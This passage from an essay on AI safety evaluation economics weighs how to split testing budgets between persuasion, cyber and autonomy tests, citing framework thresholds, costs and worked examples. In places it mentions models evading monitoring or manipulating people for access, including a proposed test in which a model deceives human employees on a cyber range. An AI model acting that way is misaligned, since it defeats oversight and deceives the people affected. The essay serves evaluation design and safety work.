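OpenAI says the new security work in its response caused great cost and delay, and that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also mistakenly flag users' legitimate work.

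The two-week training pause was mainly a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model, rather than to the test results. The restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities is a clearer example of a capability finding that changed a release.

OpenAI also didn't follow its 2025 plan exactly. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it designated Astra under the existing version. For Critical cyber abilities, that version requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI stopped some work, continued other work under stricter rules, and wrote new requirements along the way. Whether that counts as following the plan depends on whether the rules it adopted in August were those standards. OpenAI acted quickly because it had a written threshold, but it had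 to work out much of the response after the model crossed it.

OpenAI's framework has no persuasion threshold, so a persuasion result could not have triggered the same process there, even though models now outperform expert human persuaders in text conversations. At Google, such a result could delay a release, but only if the company decided that it implied severe harm in a high-stakes context.

### The duty under the EU Code of Practice

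European law gives developers a separate reason to assess persuasion. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess systemic risks including harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Code and a similar Californian law. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document covers harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

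The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for severity, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. At $10,000 per victim, a fraud would reach $1 billion with 100,000 victims, compared with the tens of millions needed under the Preparedness Framework. However, a long series of frauds might not count as one incident.

OpenAI sets three capability tiers for cyber offence and three for loss of control. It sets none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so autonomy is not settled either, but those tiers describe abilities that a test could look for, such as reliably completing complex software projects or evading monitoring.

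METR (2025) took a more uniform approach in an example framework for a hypothetical developer. For each of the same four risks, the developer sets tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers. OpenAI's version of the document lists manipulation as a risk without specifying what level of ability would lead to which action.

### Watching for harm after release

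OpenAI says it has no tiers because many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing models beforehand.

There is a good case for managing persuasion risk by monitoring how people use a model. Whether a propaganda campaign succeeds depends on accounts, audiences and money as well as on the model, and a test with paid participants measures none of these. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see how people use it, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. OpenAI says it already investigates influence operations, and has published reports on the misuse it has disrupted. If the harm builds up slowly, the developer may be able to stop a campaign before it has done most of its damage, whereas a cyberattack or a biological weapon might not leave that much time.

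Monitoring works much less well for harm that happens in private. If a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment, that person may blame the market or be too ashamed to complain. Someone who grows dependent on a chatbot's advice may never notice. A campaign that spreads its messages over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts is hard to tell from normal use, and the damage may occur on another company's website. The developer may see what the model wrote without knowing whether anyone believed it. A developer that publishes the model itself, so that anyone can run it, can't monitor most of its use.

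The worked example can show how much these objections matter. The chance of danger is still 10%, safeguards still cost $5 million, the loss is still $100 million, and the developer uses the sharper test, but the harm now builds up gradually. Monitoring is free, which is an unrealistically generous assumption. If monitoring detects the danger, it does so after 10% of the harm has occurred, and the developer then adds the safeguards.

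| Share of dangerous models that monitoring detects | Best plan without a test | Expected cost of that plan ($ million) | Value of the test ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Add safeguards before release | 5 | 3.325 |
| Half | Add safeguards before release | 5 | 3.75 |
| All | Release the model and monitor it | 1.5 | 0.675 |

If monitoring always works, the test loses about four-fifths of its value, so OpenAI's argument is largely right. But if monitoring misses half of the dangerous models, the test is worth slightly more than it would be without any monitoring, because monitoring limits the harm from some of the dangerous models that the test wrongly clears. With these stakes, releasing the model and monitoring it is better than adding safeguards from the start only if monitoring detects at least 59% of dangerous models.

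The right figure probably differs by type of harm. It could be fairly high for a large influence operation that relies on one developer's service, and much lower for fraud or emotional manipulation in private conversations. Developers can't estimate it from their own misuse reports, which contain only the cases they found. They could instead hire people to run realistic but harmless campaigns on the service and count how many the monitors catch.

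## How to divide a testing budget

An evaluator has to divide the budget before seeing any results, using what earlier tests cost and how well they worked. The table shows both for the three kinds of test. Some figures depend on assumed wages, and the running costs for persuasion and cyber leave out staff time, so these figures are only rough guides.

| | Persuasion | Cyber | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
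| Fixed cost | Unknown, though some software is free to reuse | Unknown; Zero Energy took five months to build | $190,000 to $380,000 for METR's original human baselines; cost of writing tasks unknown |
| Marginal cost per model | $1,750 to detect a 5-point difference, $44,000 to detect 1 point | $10,000 for a suite of 100 tasks; $2,000 to $4,700 for a dozen range attempts | $13,500 for the model's work, $24,000 for staff |
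| Calendar time | Unknown for a simple comparison of two models; seven months for the four expert experiments | A few days for a dozen range attempts | One to two weeks for METR's usual procedure |
| Sampling error (95%) | About 1.5 points either way in large studies | Up to 10 points either way for a suite of 100 tasks; 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 range attempts | 5 to 66 hours for an estimated horizon of 12 hours |
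| Validity | Real people, but paid conversations and low stakes | Complete attacks, but on simulated networks without active defenders | Realistic software work, but self-contained tasks with clear instructions |
| Attached action | None in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; possible safeguards or delay at Google | Safeguards at both companies; restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | None for a time horizon alone; both companies have thresholds for automating AI research |

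Fixed costs are the largest gap in the available cost data, and even running costs can be hard to find out. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its benchmarking cost, expecting an easy answer, but METR told him it wasn't so simple.

Cost estimates for similar tests can also differ widely. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for a single attempt by Mythos Preview at one of AISI's ranges. The estimate assumed 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the list price for text the model writes. Text the model reads costs $25 per million, and a model working on a long task usually reads far more than it writes, so $12,500 is a ceiling. AISI later reported that a range attempt of the same length with a Claude Opus 4 model cost about $85. The difference in the two models' prices probably explains only a small part of the gap.

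Benchmarks for ordinary AI agents run in much the same way as a full cyber suite but cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a single software benchmark can cost over $2,200. These prices cover one model with one set of prompts and tools. An evaluator who tried 20 set-ups to bring out a model's full ability would pay about 20 times as much.

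### How many models a test has to serve

Suppose a cyber suite costs $1 million to build and $10,000 to run on each model. A persuasion platform costs $100,000 to build and $60,000 per model. These are invented figures. For n models, the two cost the same when:

1,000,000 + 10,000n = 100,000 + 60,000n, so n = 900,000 / 50,000 = 18.

| Models tested | Cyber, cost per model | Persuasion, cost per model |
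| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $210,000 | $80,000 |
| 12 | $93,000 | $68,000 |
| 18 | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| 40 | $35,000 | $62,500 |

If the cyber suite saturates after 12 models, it will have cost $300,000 more than the persuasion platform, and its low running cost will never make up the difference. Saturation can come quickly. The Decoder reported that about a month after Mythos Preview first finished one of AISI's ranges, a newer version had finished them all.

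A saturated suite is still useful for testing weaker models, so those models also count towards the 18. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within 11 days of its release, so only a quick test could inform people before then.

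The break-even point also depends on the running cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with up to 50 million tokens per capture-the-flag task, and all ten were still improving at the limit. If a valid cyber test needed enough extra tokens to raise the running cost to $35,000 per model, the break-even point would rise from 18 models to 36. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the total costs of ordinary benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though any given level of performance had become much cheaper.

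Sharing the cost of building the cyber suite has the opposite effect. If two organisations split it, each needs to test only 8 models to break even. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also recommends shared platforms for studies with human participants. In this example, though, a free persuasion platform would save only $100,000, because most of the money is spent on testing each model.

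Beyond the break-even point, automation makes a cyber test cheaper than a persuasion test. The cheaper test isn't necessarily the one worth buying, since it may inform a decision that decision-makers don't need help with.

### Equal marginal value

To get the most from a fixed budget, an evaluator should compare how much the last dollar spent in each area improves decisions. If the last $1,000 spent on cyber tests adds $3,000 to the value of decisions, and the last $1,000 spent on persuasion tests adds $1,000, moving $1,000 from persuasion to cyber would gain $2,000. The evaluator should keep moving money until the last dollar adds the same value in both areas, or until one area has no money left.

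This example uses invented values, in $ million, for spending x on each area:

- Cyber: 3(1 − e^(−x/0.2))
- Persuasion: 1(1 − e^(−x/0.5))

Cyber tests can be worth at most 3 and persuasion tests at most 1. Reaching about 63% of the maximum takes spending of 0.2 on cyber tests and 0.5 on persuasion tests. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the value curve, which is 15e^(−x/0.2) for cyber and 2e^(−x/0.5) for persuasion, where x is the amount already spent on that type of test. The first dollar is therefore worth $15 if spent on cyber tests and $2 if spent on persuasion tests, a ratio of 7.5.

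Cyber should get the whole budget up to about 0.40 (0.2 × ln 7.5), the point at which another dollar spent on it is worth only $2. Beyond that, 29 cents of each extra dollar should go to cyber and 71 cents to persuasion.

| Budget | Cyber | Persuasion | Value of the next dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | $5.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | $2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.14 | $1.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | $0.85 |
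| 2.0 | 0.86 | 1.14 | $0.20 |

With a budget of 1.0, an evaluator who compared only the return on the first dollar spent on each test would spend everything on cyber and get a value of 2.98. The best split gives 3.40, and an even split gives 3.39. A rough guess at the proportions therefore loses very little value here, while leaving out persuasion loses 0.42.

A budget of 1.0 is also slightly too large. The last dollar spent adds only 85 cents of value to decisions, so a developer that can keep unspent money should stop at about 0.89, with 0.54 for cyber and 0.35 for persuasion.

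The split changes if the evaluator already has a good idea of the cyber result, perhaps because the previous model solved every task. If cyber tests can be worth at most 0.3 instead of 3, the best split of a budget of 1.0 becomes 0.24 for cyber and 0.76 for persuasion. If the cyber result is certain, any money that must be spent on testing goes to persuasion. But persuasion tests haven't become more useful, and only the first 0.35 spent on them is worth the money, so the evaluator may do better to return some of the budget.

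Chen and colleagues made this kind of choice when they left human persuaders out of their November 2025 persuasion experiment. They did so because the August models had already outperformed humans and good estimates of human persuasion already existed.

Adding the two values together, as in this example, is correct only if the cyber and persuasion results inform separate decisions.

### When a small share is wasted

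The smooth curves also depend on the assumption that the first dollar does the most good, but a small study may be too imprecise to change any decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), a paper on how search algorithms should divide their computing time, makes the related point that ranking options by value per unit of cost requires extra assumptions, such as being able to buy any amount of each.

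Suppose the first 0.3 spent on persuasion is worth nothing, and the curve from the example starts after that. The evaluator should then spend nothing on persuasion until the total budget reaches about 0.92, when the best plan jumps to about 0.46 for each area. A compromise of 0.2 for persuasion is always wrong, because it takes money from cyber tests to fund a study that can't affect anything.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator can't use the money outside testing. If the money could be used elsewhere, the persuasion study wouldn't be worth running, because even at its best size it would cost 0.65 and be worth only 0.5.

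An evaluator with too little money for a useful persuasion study could pool its budget with another organisation's, or save over two model releases and run one adequate study. It could also narrow the question to one kind of harm in one country.

### Another run, a better test or a clearer threshold

Money budgeted for "persuasion" or "cyber" can pay for more runs of an existing test, a better test, or work on what the developer will do with the result. Even within one area, these options can differ greatly in value.

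More runs help when chance or a low token limit is the main source of error, but extra tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, from 16 million to 30 million, and scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points. When they split the same number of tokens across ten short attempts instead of one long one, the success rate rose by about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6 points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The gain was generally smaller for newer models.

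An evaluator can also choose which tasks to repeat. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested a method for doing this by replaying 824 recorded attempts at 70 airline customer-service tasks. It chose each task based on how harmful a failure would be and the results of earlier attempts. With 50 attempts, the method found 86% of the failures that a perfect search could have found, weighted by harm, compared with 25% when attempts were spread evenly across tasks. The advantage shrank with larger budgets. Evaluators could try this on dangerous capabilities by repeating the tasks where a success would be most worrying. They couldn't use the raw average as an overall success rate, because the method picks an unrepresentative set of tasks.

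METR's 2024 protocol has a sensible stopping rule for showing that a model is below a threshold. If the 95% interval still includes the threshold, the protocol allows the evaluator either to run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for repeated checks, or to treat the model as if it were above the threshold. The second option makes sense when the safeguards cost less than the extra runs.

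A better test is worth more when the existing tasks are too few or too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others, so although the interval is narrower, more of the result now depends on those estimated lengths. In persuasion, a better test often means more topics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) covered 707 political issues, so no single issue could affect the average much.

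Setting thresholds means deciding which results would lead to which actions. It takes time from staff who understand the harm and have the authority to commit the developer to those actions, and the same thresholds can be used for many later models.

### Should persuasion thresholds come first?

A study can't improve a decision if the developer ignores it. Suppose a persuasion study follows the smooth curve in the earlier example, but the developer has only a 30% chance of acting on the result. Spending 0.43 on the study is then worth 0.17 instead of 0.57. If the evaluator moves 0.1 of this money to threshold work, and this raises the chance of action to 80%, the smaller study is worth 0.38. Moving the money is worthwhile as long as the chance of action rises to at least 36%.

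The threshold also determines what kind of study the evaluator needs. A study that has to detect a 1-point change in opinion needs far more participants than one that has to detect 5 points. If the concern is people giving away money, the evaluator should measure donations instead of opinions. Detecting a difference in donations equal to 5% of the bonus participants can give away would cost about $8,100 in participant pay. An evaluator who recruits participants before setting the threshold could spend the money measuring the wrong outcome.

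It also helps to set thresholds early because an unwelcome result can influence how people choose them. METR warns that developers who revise their tests after a model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to design tests that give the answer they want.

But it is hard to choose a threshold without data. Nobody knows how many points of attitude change in an experiment correspond to a given number of fraud victims, and discussion alone won't settle it. Running studies can provide useful evidence for setting thresholds, such as Akbulut and colleagues' finding that results for one kind of decision didn't predict results for others well. An early threshold could also give a false sense of precision. A developer might promise to act at 15 points because the number is easy to check, although a model that shifted vulnerable people's attitudes by 10 points could do more harm.

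An outside evaluator can't make a developer adopt its threshold. If the developer is unlikely to agree, the money may do more good in a study that informs governments or the public.

For a developer planning a large persuasion study, the best order is probably a small pilot, a provisional threshold, and then the main study. The pilot may be too small to inform a release by itself, but it can show how much people's responses vary and which outcomes are worth measuring. *Search as Computation Allocation* includes this kind of benefit in a step's value by counting the later choices the step makes possible. The case for starting with thresholds is weaker in cyber, where a developer often already has some written plan and may learn more from a harder test.

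### Neglected areas and severe harms

Evaluators can estimate a test's value most confidently in areas where they already have good tests. If they fund only tests whose value they can show, persuasion tests may stay poor because nobody pays to improve them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared collection of AI test results, suggests using such data to find overtested capabilities and neglected risks. Counting tests can reveal an area that nobody covers, though not how much of the budget each area should get.

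Evaluators can partly correct for this by counting a new test's value for later models as well as the next one. They also have reason to start early. In Bova and colleagues' theoretical model, an evaluator that starts building good tests later has to spend more in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger, and it knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

Cottier (2025) similarly argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that an expensive test today can give warning of what many people will soon be able to afford, because the price of using an ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year once a leading model has it. He estimated that thorough, timely testing of new AI abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The argument applies to persuasion as well as cyber, although persuasive conversations are already cheap.

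A severe harm can also justify an imprecise test. If persuasion tests in the example could be worth up to 4 instead of 1, because the harm they might prevent is larger, persuasion should get 0.62 of a budget of 1.0 and cyber 0.38. But more severe harm doesn't always make a test more valuable. If the loss in the earlier example with safeguards that cost 5 were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%. Even if the sharper test found no danger, the chance would still be 1.2%, so the developer would add them anyway and the test would be worth nothing. When the possible harm is this large and the safeguards are cheap, the money should go to safeguards.

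Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have to assess harmful manipulation, whatever the marginal value of doing so. An evaluator should therefore set aside money for that assessment first and divide only what is left. A token study could still waste that money, so a developer with a small budget might do better to base its assessment on published experiments and misuse monitoring, if regulators accept that.

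### Tests that inform two areas

A cyber or autonomy test that includes people can provide evidence about more than one danger. METR's definition of autonomy risk includes models that hire or manipulate people to get a task done. An autonomy test without people can't measure that ability, and a persuasion test that gives the model its target and message measures only part of it.

Human-uplift studies already include people in cyber tests, but as attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such study, done for AISI with 157 participants. With about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, much longer than an automated test takes. Its results help with decisions about misuse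 by people with limited skill, but not much with decisions about persuasion.

An evaluator could also learn about persuasion by using people as targets. If a model makes 12 attempts at a cyber range and can message 10 people playing employees in each, paying them $15 each would add $150 per attempt. That would nearly double the $168 median cost of an attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The evaluator would see how the model responds when it needs a person's help, and could estimate, to within about 9 percentage points, the share of people who give it access.

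The design has several difficulties. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without talking to anyone, so the range would need a stage that the model can't pass by hacking alone. The median attempt lasts about 15 hours, and the employees would have to be available when the model contacts them. They would also have to consent to possible deception, which could make them more suspicious than real staff. The results would apply only to tricking people into giving access, so political persuasion and bad financial advice would still need separate tests.

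A combined test makes the most sense when the developer is mainly worried about an attack that needs both skills. For other decisions, two simpler tests will usually give clearer results.

### A procedure for an evaluator

The steps below list these calculations in order. Several steps depend on judgements that testing can't provide, and the evaluator should write those judgements down before seeing any results.

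1. **List the decisions.** For each one, record its date and what the developer would do without another test. These are mostly facts, although a vague safety framework may leave the default action open to judgement.
2. **Estimate the danger.** Give a probability that the model is dangerous in each area, the loss if it is, and the cost and effectiveness of safeguards. The probability and the loss are judgements. Safeguard costs may be available from earlier releases.
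3. **Say what result would change the plan.** This is a judgement too. If nobody can name such a result, put threshold work on the list before a large study.
4. **Price each purchase separately.** List extra runs, better tests, threshold work and any combined test, with staff, containment and ethics review included. Remove anything that would finish too late, unless it would help with later models. Past bills can supply many of the costs, but how long a new test will last before it saturates is a judgement.
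5. **Estimate the errors.** Sampling error comes from the number of people, tasks and attempts. How well the test represents real harm is a judgement, and it may matter more than sampling error.
6. **Calculate the value at several sizes.** Include the smallest study that could change a decision. This step is arithmetic once the inputs are in place.
7. **Choose the best combination.** Set aside what the law requires, then compare whole plans, including one that leaves some money unspent. Where the evaluator can buy any amount of two tests, the last dollar should be worth the same in both.
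8. **Change the judgements and repeat.** If the best plan stays the same when the probability of danger doubles or halves, the evaluator can stop debating it. If the plan changes, that probability deserves more attention.

Suppose a developer has $100,000 and four weeks before a release, and its previous model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Running Zero Energy again would cost about $2,000, but the developer already expects the new model to succeed. A harder range might take five months to build, so it could help only with later releases. If the developer decides that a 5-point change in opinion would matter, 20 comparisons across different subjects and countries would cost about $35,000 in participant pay. Comparisons of donations at the same precision would cost about $162,000, which is over budget, and need some 46,000 conversations, perhaps more than the developer could arrange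 in four weeks. It would then have to limit the comparisons to the few subjects and countries that matter most, or spend part of the money on the harder range for next time.
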